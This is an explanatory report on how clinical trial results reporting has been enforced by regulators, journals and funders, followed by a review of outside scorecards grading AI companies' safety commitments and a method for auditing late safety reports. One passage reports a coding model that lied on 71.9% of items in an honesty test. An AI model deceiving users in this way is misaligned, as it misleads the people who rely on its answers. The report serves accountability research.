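Some trials that the tracker lists as unreported have published results elsewhere. Goldacre and colleagues searched by hand for a random sample of 100 such trials and found results for 46 in journals and another five in less formal publications. The number of trials missing results on the register is therefore roughly twice the number for which nobody can find any. The sponsors of the published trials had still broken the rule, which requires results on the register itself, where they are easy to find, follow a standard format and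 must include every planned outcome.

### The European audit of 2018

In 2018, European rules were broader than American law but had weaker enforcement. A 2012 European Commission guideline required sponsors to report results for every drug trial on the EU register, except most phase 1 trials, within 12 months of completion. It also applied retroactively to trials from 2004 onward. Because of delays with the EMA's software, sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to comply, and those that didn't faced no formal penalty.

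Goldacre and colleagues counted 7,274 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported results for 3,601 of them, or 49.5%. Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors.

Trials were also more likely to be reported if their sponsor had many trials on the register. The audit divided trials into quarters by their sponsor's number of registered trials, and the reporting rate was 77.9% in the top quarter and 18.4% in the bottom one. Large companies run many trials, so sponsor size and type overlap, but each was still strongly associated with reporting after the team adjusted for the other.

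The gap between companies and universities was far wider than in the American audit of 2020. One reason may be that the rule covered old trials, so a university might have had to report a study that finished in 2005, after the people who ran it had changed jobs or retired. Goldacre and colleagues also suspected that universities were less aware of the rule and unclear about whose job reporting was. The sponsor is legally responsible, but in practice the work falls to the lead scientist or an administrator.

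The most encouraging finding in the audit is that the big companies complied almost perfectly, even though the guideline carried no fines. Goldacre and colleagues took this as evidence that such compliance is practical when a rule clearly covers every trial. However, drug companies depend far more than universities on the goodwill of the agency that approves their products.

### British universities and the House of Commons

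The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs who examine science policy, wrote to named universities in 2018 and 2019 about their unpublished trial results. It can question witnesses in public but can't impose fines.

By May 2021 the most active non-commercial sponsors in Britain had posted results for 94% of their due trials on the EU register. The best comparison from before the letters is the 11.0% that Goldacre and colleagues found in January 2018, but that figure covers non-commercial sponsors across Europe, including many that had run only one or two trials. The large British universities may well have started higher. Even so, a rise to 94% from anywhere near 11% is the biggest improvement in either the American or the European record.

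Being named on the EU tracker, which went online in September 2018, does not seem to have been enough to make sponsors report. The tracker listed French and Dutch universities as well as British ones, but reporting rates still differed between countries. In May 2021 the rate for leading non-commercial sponsors was 69% in Belgium and 58% in Germany, and Spain, France and the Netherlands came last. Across 59 such sponsors, including Britain's, it was 55%.

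Regulators also pressed sponsors during these years. In September 2018, Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018) reported that the agency planned to pursue late sponsors. In June 2019 the EMA, the European Commission and the heads of the national agencies sent sponsors a joint letter reminding them of the rule (Mezher, 2019, *European Regulators Urge Sponsors to Publish Clinical Trial Results*). This pressure probably helps explain why reporting rose across Europe. The share of due trials without results fell from about half in January 2018 to almost 30% in May 2021. *European regulators urged to crack down on missing clinical trial results* (Iacobucci, 2021) put the number still in breach at that point at over 4,000. The joint letter went to sponsors in every country, so it can't easily explain why Britain did so much better than France.

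The committee's letters are the obvious difference, and the timing fits. But the evidence doesn't prove that the letters were the cause, because the 2018 audit gives no rates by country and British universities could have been ahead before any MP wrote to them. The efforts of Britain's regulator and campaigners may also have differed from those elsewhere.

The October 2020 count of thirty British universities still found a large backlog on the American register, nearly all of it from trials that American law did not cover. If the universities had become better at publishing in general, they should have improved there too. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that universities were confining their efforts to the drug trials on the EU register, which are a small minority of the trials they run. Trials of surgery or psychotherapy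 can matter just as much to patients. Universities seem to have fixed what outsiders were counting, which suggests that outside pressure had a real but narrow effect.

The tracker and the committee were probably more effective together than either would have been alone. The tracker gave MPs the current list of missing results they needed to write to universities, and the list had more effect once someone with authority asked the head of a university to explain it. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* gives a similar account for Europe, where an advocacy campaign accompanied the tracker and eventually led policymakers to demand change, after which institutions improved rapidly.

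The American experience is consistent with this. The Oxford group was already listing overdue American trials in 2018, and the share of results reported on time stopped rising that July. However, the British figure counts results posted at any time, so a university could raise its score by clearing a backlog. The American figure counts only results reported on time, so a sponsor can't raise it by posting overdue ones. Giving credit for late results may be more lenient, but it also gives sponsors that have missed a deadline a reason to report.

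### From guideline to law

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, made the old guideline a legal duty and introduced a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors must post a scientific summary and a lay summary within 12 months of the end of a trial, or six months if the trial involved children, unless they have an extension. The EMA runs the register, while national regulators supervise the trials and can punish sponsors.

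Those powers vary widely. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported on seven countries that had passed legislation: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Three had not yet set a penalty. Most of the others had maximum fines between €25,000 and €50,000, while Belgium's went up to €250,000. The Belgian maximum equals about 25 days of the original American daily fine. The powers also apply only to drug trials launched after January 2022, according to Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022), so they did not cover the backlog on the old register.

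Regulators didn't expect to use these fines much, saying the legal process would be complex and slow, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*. They used reminders instead. The EMA drew up lists of overdue trials on the old register, and regulators in six of the seven countries contacted the sponsors. RAPS reported that this improved reporting, though there was no control group to show by how much.

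The first audit of the new register appeared in 2026. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, reports that his team checked the first 234 phase 2 to phase 4 trials whose results were due. He had expected "a handful of trials that had fallen through the cracks". Sponsors had posted full results on time for 116 trials and late for another 20. The remaining 98 lacked full results.

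A letter to the EMA's management board from Health Action International (2026) and 19 other groups divides those 98 trials into three groups. Forty-seven had no scientific summary, and four had no lay summary. For the other 47, the sponsor had uploaded a document that omitted the number of participants, the data for a main outcome, or both. Some of these documents stated that nobody had analysed the results yet. The register accepted the documents because nobody was checking what they contained.

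The compliance rate therefore depends heavily on what the auditor accepts as a result:

| Standard applied to the first 234 trials | Trials that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full results, on time | 116 | 49.6% |
| Full results, on time or late | 136 | 58.1% |
| A scientific results document of any kind | 187 | 79.9% |

The last row is closest to the method of the 2018 audit, which looked only for a link to results. By that standard, the 80% reported under the new law compares well with the 49.5% under the old guideline, although the old figure includes trials that had ended many years earlier. Citeline, which sells compliance services to sponsors, points out that Bruckner's team checked for only two of the 24 items the law requires, so even the "full" results may be incomplete. But the team also could not see which sponsors had extensions, so some trials in the late or missing groups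 may have broken no rule.

The United States is stricter about the content of entries, which often go through several rounds of quality review. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* puts the cost of this review at up to $14.5 million a year and argues that Europe should fund something similar.

### What Europe changed in 2026

The health groups sent their letter on 15 June 2026, and the European Medicines Agency replied on 2 July. Its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) announced that the register now emailed sponsors as well as showing them alerts when they logged in. National regulators could now see which results were late in their own country. A few months earlier, one regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify its overdue trials. The agency also promised better guidance and quarterly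 public figures. It announced no fines, which are a matter for the member states, and wrote only that those states were "considering further measures".

The quarterly figures had begun to appear by the autumn, and they show that less than 10% of due trials lacked results, according to Bruckner (2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). He praised the European Medicines Agency for publishing a proportion, because a count of posted results would rise every year no matter how many sponsors broke the law.

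That same month, Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, gave a very different figure, reporting that only 48% of results were posted within the legal deadline, and presented the EMA's steps as new enforcement measures. The agency's July letter does not contain that figure. The closest match is the 49.6% from Bruckner's audit, and the 48% may be a version of it. Calling the EMA's steps "enforcement" also overstates them, since they consist of emails, monitoring and quarterly statistics.

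Both numbers can be right, because one counts results that arrived on time and the other counts results that are still missing. A trial that reports three months late fails by the first measure and passes by the second. The EMA also appears to count any uploaded document as a result, including the kind that Bruckner's team rejected. In the audit, 20% of trials had no scientific document. A fall to below 10% by the autumn could mean that the reminders worked, but the EMA's access to extension records would also lower its figure, as would the extra time sponsors had to report.

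Bruckner noted that sponsors now receive automatic reminders before, on and after the due date, but that the system seems to have no further step, such as a formal warning letter, for those who ignore them. Citeline reported in 2026 that no sponsor had yet been sanctioned for failing to report on the new register. Europe is now in much the same position as the United States, in that the law allows fines but sponsors in practice get reminders, although in Europe every sponsor gets them.

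Public naming of sponsors has since fallen behind. The Oxford tracker uses the old register, and the EMA shares its list of late trials with regulators but not with the public. TranspariMED suggested that some national agencies might prefer to keep their performance hidden. [A Polish team](https://ctis.eu/transparency) has started to fill the gap with a dashboard that scores individual sponsors on the new register.

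 Its overall compliance rate differs from the EMA's, possibly because the team can't see extensions.

Groups that name sponsors for missing results still have much to do in France. Of the trials that French public institutions completed in 2021, only 21% had results on a register within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). The public hospitals of Greater Paris have since promised to post all the results of trials they fund by 2028.

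Britain, now outside the EU system, has moved from parliamentary letters to regulation. Citeline reported that enforcement of new UK rules on registering trials and publishing results would begin on 28 April 2026. It will take time to learn whether the rules improve reporting at the universities that had already reached 94%, but they could have more effect on sponsors that no committee had written to.

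## Journals and research funders as enforcers

Researchers who run trials rely on medical journals to publish their work and on funders to pay for it. A journal can reject a paper, and a funder can stop a payment, without going to court. Both can therefore penalise a sponsor far more easily than the FDA can fine one.

### The journal editors' deadline

In 2004, registers listed only a small proportion of the world's trials. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register some trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, but most other registration was voluntary. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, which included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would stop considering papers about unregistered trials.

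ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required researchers to register a trial by the time the first patient joined if enrolment began after 1 July 2005. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials that had started earlier. Phase 1 trials were exempt. The register had to be free, searchable, open to everyone and run by a non-profit organisation, and the editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

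*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the register before and after the September deadline. The register grew by 73%, from 13,153 studies on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, with most of the increase around 13 September.

Between May and October, the number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825, and the number registered by companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734. The number of organisations using the register almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

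Registrations peaked around the editors' deadline, and the other pressures that year don't explain that timing. Scandals over the undisclosed risks of the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had made trial secrecy a public issue, and Congress was considering a stricter law. Companies also began registering trials that the 1997 law did not cover, because they fell outside the FDA's system for investigational drugs. The number of these on the register rose from 77 to 1,348. Zarin and her colleagues, who worked for the library that maintains the register, concluded that the journals' policy had changed behaviour. They couldn't say what share of trials complied, because nobody knew how many trials there were.

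Some companies registered their trials but revealed as little as possible. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries gave a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. That month, *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) warned that the editors would check each entry's 20 required fields and treat blank or uninformative fields as inadequate. By October, only one of Merck's 184 entries was still vague. GlaxoSmithKline improved less, and 21% of its entries still did not identify the drug.

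Journal editors required companies to register a trial's main outcome, but the register's software let them leave the entry blank, and they did so for 24% of the trials they added between May and October. Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 trials. When Zarin and colleagues examined 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies, only 31% gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the researchers later switched to an outcome that looked better.

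### Late registration

Registration prevents this kind of switching only if it comes before the results. A researcher who waits to see the data before registering a trial can choose the most flattering outcome as the main one, or leave a failed trial off the register. The editors' current guidance, ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, lists the purposes of registration and says that registering late "meets none of these purposes".

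The editors had relaxed the September 2005 deadline. According to ICMJE's FAQ page, *Clinical Trials Registration*, they accepted that their statement had been unclear and agreed to consider trials begun before July 2005 if the researchers had registered them before submitting the paper. For later trials, they still required registration before the first patient enrolled.

Many researchers still registered late. In *When are clinical trials registered?*, Harriman and Patel (2016) found that researchers had registered in advance only 31% of 108 trials published in the BMC series of journals in 2013. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent studies with higher rates of advance registration, including 59% for rheumatology trials and 69% for a group of Swiss trials. It also cites a study of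 the ICMJE's own member journals, which found that researchers had not registered about a third of the trials in advance, more than ten years after the rule began.

Blanco and colleagues then identified 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 whose authors had broken the registration rule. Of these, 146 were registered late, 7 were on a register the editors don't accept, and 23 weren't registered at all. Half of the late registrations came more than 193 days after the first patient enrolled, and a quarter came about 18 months late or more.

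*The BMJ* published one of the 176 flagged trials, after its authors explained that a wrong email address had delayed their registration by a few days. Other journals published 154, bringing the total to 155, or 88%. Of these, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 of the 155 papers disclosed the registration problem. A strict editor therefore delayed most authors and perhaps kept them out of a more prestigious journal, but didn't stop them from publishing. Because the study included only trials that editors had already flagged, it doesn't show how common such trials are.

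Authors' own statements were a poor check. *The BMJ* later began asking authors whether they had registered their trials in advance, and of the 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 said they had registered in advance. Some may have misunderstood the question, and American law adds to the confusion by allowing registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. An editor has to compare the enrolment date with the registration date, and even that can fail, because researchers sometimes change a trial's start date on the register.

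The ICMJE has no system for checking whether journals follow its recommendations. Until April 2025, it published a list of journals that claimed to, but it dropped the list because of doubts about its accuracy.

### Why the rule worked quickly, and what it left undone

The rule had a fast effect in 2005 because editors controlled access to leading journals, where a paper can make an academic's career or help a company persuade doctors. An editor could look up a trial's registration in a few minutes. Refusal was automatic, at least in principle, because unregistered trials were ineligible.

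Complying also took researchers little effort. They had to fill in 20 fields describing a trial they had already planned, which is much less work than preparing a full set of results.

The timing of the demand was just as important, because a company doesn't know at the start of a trial whether the drug will work. To be able to publish a success in a major journal, it has to register the trial then, and the entry stays on the register if the drug fails. The rule could therefore expose failed trials even though the only penalty was that journals would refuse to publish the paper.

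The threat of rejection loses much of its force once the results are in, because a company with a disappointing result may be happy not to submit a paper. In 2004 the editors called registration "only part of the means to an end". In their current guidance, they tell authors to meet any requirements from funders and regulators to post results. The journals also don't count a short summary on a register as prior publication, which removes one excuse for not posting.

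Trials can be registered and still go unpublished. *Getting our house in order*, an audit of trials supported by two Oxford research centres, found that only 4 of 286 trials were unregistered. But of the 112 that had finished at least a year before the audit, 37 had no publication that the auditors could find. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* cites a study of registered NIH-funded trials in which researchers published 46% of the trials within 30 months, and a third were still unpublished after an average of 51 months.

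### The National Institutes of Health

Funders have a stronger hold than journals do over researchers who would rather not publish, because those researchers still need money. US law relies on this hold by requiring the NIH to verify that a grantee has posted any results due under the law before it releases the rest of a grant or awards a new one. If results are missing, the NIH must give the grantee 30 days to post them. Since January 2017, NIH policy has also required reporting for every trial the agency funds, including those the law exempts.

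The US health department's inspector general checked whether the NIH was using this power. Its report, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), covered all 72 NIH-funded trials it identified with results due in 2019 or 2020. The NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and universities, hospitals and other outside institutions ran the rest.

| Who ran the trial | On time | Late | Missing | Total |
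|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH scientists | 20 | 11 | 5 | 36 |
| Outside institutions | 15 | 1 | 20 | 36 |
| All | 35 | 12 | 25 | 72 |

Just under half of the trials reported on time, and about a third (25 trials) had no results when the auditors first checked in early 2021. By February 2022, researchers had submitted results for 14 of the 25, and another turned out to have recruited no patients. The audit was under way during that year and may have prompted some of the submissions.

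The NIH followed up with its own scientists much more than with outside institutions. It began reminding its scientists about six months before the deadline for reporting results, and sent noncompliance notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. It sent outside institutions no advance reminders, and its central office for grants policy sent a notice to only one of the 21 that missed the deadline. That institution then reported its results, 299 days late. The difference in follow-up may explain why 11 of the 16 NIH scientists eventually reported, but only one of the 21 outside institutions did. However, the NIH scientists also had more reason to respond because the NIH employs them.

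The NIH did not withhold money from either group. Of the 37 researchers or institutions that missed the deadline, 21 began another NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. An NIH official told the auditors that cutting off grants would halt funding to the entire institution, so the agency preferred to work with university staff.

If the NIH stopped all of a large university's grants because one cardiologist failed to post a result, it would punish thousands of people who had nothing to do with it. University leaders can probably guess that the NIH won't do this. The sanction is too large to be credible, even though the NIH controls money that universities badly want and can look up missing results on its own register.

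The NIH accepted all three of the audit's recommendations, including one to take enforcement action. Under a policy introduced in January 2022, if the NIH's own scientists fail to report results, managers can refuse to approve their new trials, record the failure in a performance review and, in the worst case, dismiss them. The NIH reported later that year that all of its own scientists had since submitted their results, and that those who received notices had done so within 30 days. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few months.

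The NIH promised a more proportionate penalty for outside institutions. When grantees filed the progress report required for the next year's money, software would now check whether their trials had met the reporting rules. If they had not, the NIH would withhold the next instalment of that grant. The HHS Office of Inspector General marked all three recommendations as implemented in March 2023. This confirms that the NIH changed its procedures, but it doesn't show how many outside grantees now report.

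Deborah Zarin, who had led the 2005 study and later directed ClinicalTrials.gov, called it "disappointing and indeed shocking" that the NIH, in its response, kept stressing how hard it was to post results, according to BioSpace's *NIH Inspector General Half of Clinical Trials Fail to Meet Reporting Standards*. Researchers did have trouble with the system, which they told the auditors was awkward to use and could overwrite old entries with new data, but researchers on the 35 trials that reported on time had used the same system.

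Withholding the next instalment of a grant may also come too late, because the grant has often run out by the time results are due. Fagan points out that universities could discipline researchers who put the institution's funding at risk, but universities have little reason to do so while the NIH does not withhold that funding.

### British funders that withhold money

The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, has tested a narrower threat. Since February 2020, it has been able to suspend a trial's funding if the researchers have not registered the trial within a year of starting. They must use ISRCTN, a British-based register, or for global trials a regional register recognised by the World Health Organization. MRC (2025) reported that compliance rose from 56% of trials funded before February 2020 to 98% (49 out of 50) afterwards.

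The Medical Research Council (MRC) never suspended anyone's funding. Three lead investigators ignored repeated reminders, then registered their trials once staff told them that suspension letters were being drafted. The only trial that stayed noncompliant had ended years before the MRC noticed the problem, so there was no funding left to suspend.

Researchers had already registered all 141 trials in the review on some public register, often ClinicalTrials.gov, which the MRC doesn't accept. The threat mostly led them to move entries to the right register, so the increase from 56% to 98% revealed no hidden trials. It did persuade three people who hadn't acted on reminders.

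The threat did not apply to results, which the MRC wants within 24 months of a trial's end. Of 58 trials that had reached that point, 41 had reported on time, 12 had reported late and 5 had not reported. MRC's *Review of clinical trials* describes the share reporting within 24 months, 71%, as "largely unchanged" from earlier audits. The share reporting within 12 months rose from 37% in MRC (2022) to 45%. The MRC therefore saw a much larger improvement in registration, which it had backed with a financial threat, than in results reporting. However, reporting results is harder than registering a trial, and the pandemic delayed some of the trials.

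Another British programme, Health Technology Assessment, pays for studies of treatments used in the National Health Service. It keeps some influence over researchers after a trial ends by holding back part of each grant until they deliver a final report. Their contract requires the report, and the programme publishes it in its own journal almost regardless of the result.

*Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) examined 628 projects whose reports were due by December 2011. The funding programme had published 582 of the reports and expected to publish 19 more, or 95.7% in total. Among projects commissioned after 2002, the figure was 98%. Only two teams that finished their projects never delivered a draft, and both had started in 1993, before the programme adopted its current procedures.

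Those percentages slightly overstate the programme's performance, because most of the projects reviewed existing evidence and had no patients to recruit. The programme had published or expected to publish reports on 181 of the 201 projects that collected new data, or 90%. Chinnery, Young and colleagues (2013), in *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies*, compared the programme's publication rate of 92% for research that collected new data with 68% for NIH-funded trials. They also found a median of 22 months from the end of a study to publication.

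The programme's results can't be credited to the held-back payment alone. Turner and colleagues, several of whom worked for the centre that manages the programme, also point to its choice of research questions, its close monitoring and the guaranteed space in its journal. The programme used these measures together, so their effects can't be separated in the figures. But the payment does solve two problems that the NIH couldn't. The penalty falls only on the team that owes the report, and the programme doesn't have to decide to punish anyone, because the team isn't paid in full until it delivers the report.

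## What outside scorecards of AI companies' promises found

Academics and campaign groups grade what AI companies have published against what they promised, but nobody withholds payment from a company until its safety report arrives. The scorecards show which kinds of information companies tend not to disclose. None of the main ones gives the figures that DeVito's team produced for clinical trials: how many reports were due, how many arrived on time and how late the rest were.

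### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues, who were affiliated with Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the most direct test of the 2023 pledges. They scored companies on 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the team found public documents showing it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise.

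The team accepted only documents that the companies had chosen to publish by the end of 2024, such as model cards, technical reports and blog posts, and ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis. Each company therefore controlled its own score, but the team could not check whether the documents were accurate.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Large sponsors also had the best record in the trial audits.

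Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17% according to the study's abstract but 22.9% according to its results section. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks in the score tables but is listed in the text among the 11 companies with zero.

A zero on this commitment can mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but says little about it, which is sensible if the details would help an attacker. The team may also have missed a document. For most of the commitments, companies never promised to publish proof of compliance, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. The 17% measures how much companies disclose about their security, not the share of promises they kept.

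High scores also need careful interpretation. The average score for watermarking, which marks AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, was 92%, partly because companies whose models don't generate sound or images received the points automatically. The team also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

Public reporting is different because the promise is to publish, so a score of zero comes close to showing that a company broke it. The average score was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. Only seven reported on risks to society, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Anthropic was the only company to score on all seven reporting indicators. OpenAI, which ranked first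 overall, missed two, limitations and appropriate uses.

Companies are evidently willing to publish the part of a report that helps sell the model. But not all of the 11 companies without credit for safety evaluations broke a promise, because some of them mostly don't develop models and the commitments cover only releases above a certain level of capability. The study also has no indicator for timing, so a late report earned as many points as a prompt one.

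### The Seoul Tracker and Watchtower

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog that takes public donations, runs two trackers. Its director, Tyler Johnston, applies tactics from animal rights campaigns to AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*. OpenAI subpoenaed the group during its legal fight with Elon Musk, and an OpenAI executive publicly questioned the group's origins. Johnston replied that the group had never taken money from Musk, Futurism reported.

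The Seoul Tracker grades the 16 original signers of the Seoul commitments on the safety frameworks they promised to publish by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but a letter grade also includes a judgement of its quality. Johnston himself described the grades as "one opinionated take" and told readers not to take them too seriously. A separate assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also gave low scores, with a median of about 18% across twelve frameworks. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The assessment also found many commitments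 too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

The public grades don't seem to have led many companies without frameworks to publish them. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December. French universities also responded little to being listed on the EU tracker.

Watchtower, the group's other tracker, records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI published a full framework, six months late. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could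 catch this because xAI had put a number in its framework and published the test result.

Watchtower also covers promises that a company withdraws before breaking them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. A scorecard that compares conduct only with the current policy would miss the withdrawal.

The Midas Project decides which cases to include in Watchtower and how to read disputed policies, and the companies contest some of its readings. Like any list of violations, Watchtower also can't give a failure rate, because that would require counting the times companies kept their promises.

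### The transparency and safety indexes

Two other groups score companies repeatedly, so their results should show whether disclosure is improving. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data sources to the model's effects once people use it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and gave them an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

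Part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its questions for the first time, raised the standard for several answers, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some had clearly become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

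The scores also depend on how much companies cooperate. In 2024 the team began asking developers to submit their own reports, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. These disclosures accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58, which suggests that companies can be prompted to reveal more through a scorecard when they choose to take part. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

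Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the 2025 table.

The index's main weakness as a measure of safety reporting is its breadth, because a developer can earn many points for describing its data and energy use. IBM, for example, got its record score on the index a year after receiving no credit for reporting safety evaluations in the White House study. The two projects are also not fully independent, because they share a scoring method and two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised that year's scores.

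The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its largest donor has been Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent it to seven outside experts, who graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best.

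Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI ranked second, with a C in the results table and a C+ in the text, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. Axios reported this finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

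These grades are expert opinion. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute publishes only the averages. It acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. On some indicators, companies get credit for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, such as by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. None of the ten indicators under "Information Sharing" covers whether a company published its latest safety report on time.

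### Why the reports are hard to compare

A scorecard would be easier to produce and harder to dispute if safety reports had a common layout, but they are far from having one. *AI Transparency Atlas*, the December 2025 study of model documentation by researchers at the College of Wooster and New York University, found 947 different section names across the 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

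The leading companies also write about different things, so renaming the sections would not be enough. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 described the most extensive safety testing, including attacks by several outside groups. Those for Meta's Llama 4 gave more attention to its environmental footprint, and xAI's concentrated on which requests Grok 4.1 refuses. A reader who wants to know which of the three models is most likely to deceive users may not find comparable tests.

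The same study tried to get around the problem with software. For each of 50 models, a program searched the web for documentation on a fixed list of topics, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Evaluating all 50 cost less than $3 in total. The largest gaps in documentation were on deceptive behaviour, invented facts and child safety.

By this method, xAI was among the best-documented developers, at about 80%, although it tied for last on the transparency index and failed the Safety Index. All three results can be correct, because the program gave points for covering a topic in any public document, while the Safety Index panel judged the quality of xAI's testing. But a company can choose which score to quote. Clinical-trial audits leave less room for this because they check for results in predefined tables.

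### How to measure lateness without a register

Auditors of American clinical trials start with an official list of trials, a completion date for each and a standard form for the results, but auditors of AI companies have to create the equivalents themselves. Each choice they make affects what they find.

No government lists the model releases that require a report under the White House or Seoul commitments. A company can also train a model, dislike the results and never disclose that the model exists, so an outside auditor can only check models that have been launched.

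Volunteers maintain catalogues that would help. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took release dates and other details from two of them, hub-stats for models on Hugging Face and models.dev for models that companies run on their own servers. They also had to use software to match names, because one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Even with a perfect catalogue, the auditor would still have to decide which releases the promises cover.

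The start date is just as open to argument. A company may use a model internally for weeks, offer it to selected customers, release it to the public as an "experimental" version, and only later announce the finished product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Since the White House promise concerns public releases, the fairest start date is probably the first day ordinary users could try the model, whatever the company called that version.

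The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a report. The 2026 European trial audit is a good precedent because it counted documents of any kind and, separately, those with the required contents. An AI audit could limit the second count to documents that contain everything the White House text lists, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

Each model's delay is its report date minus its release date. The share on time is the fraction of models that required a report and had no delay, out of all models that required one. To find the median delay, the auditor orders the models by delay, puts those that still have no report at the end, and takes the middle one. If more than half have no report, the median is longer than any delay observed so far.

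Suppose an auditor checks five invented models on 1 July:

| Model | First public use | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January | 10 January | 0 days |
| B | 3 February | 3 February | 0 days |
| C | 20 February | 13 March | 21 days |
| D | 4 March | 15 April | 42 days |
| E | 1 April | None | More than 91 days |

Two of the five reports (40%) were on time, and the median delay was 21 days. If the auditor left out model E because it had no report, the median would fall to 10.5 days, so a company could improve its record by never publishing its most overdue report.

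Suppose the company says that model C was only an experiment until its official launch on 13 March. The share of reports on time rises to 60% and the median delay falls to zero. If the company also persuades the auditor that model E was a minor update that didn't need a report, the share rises to three out of four, or 75%. Neither change makes any report arrive sooner, so an auditor should publish the rules before counting and show how the result changes under other reasonable rules.

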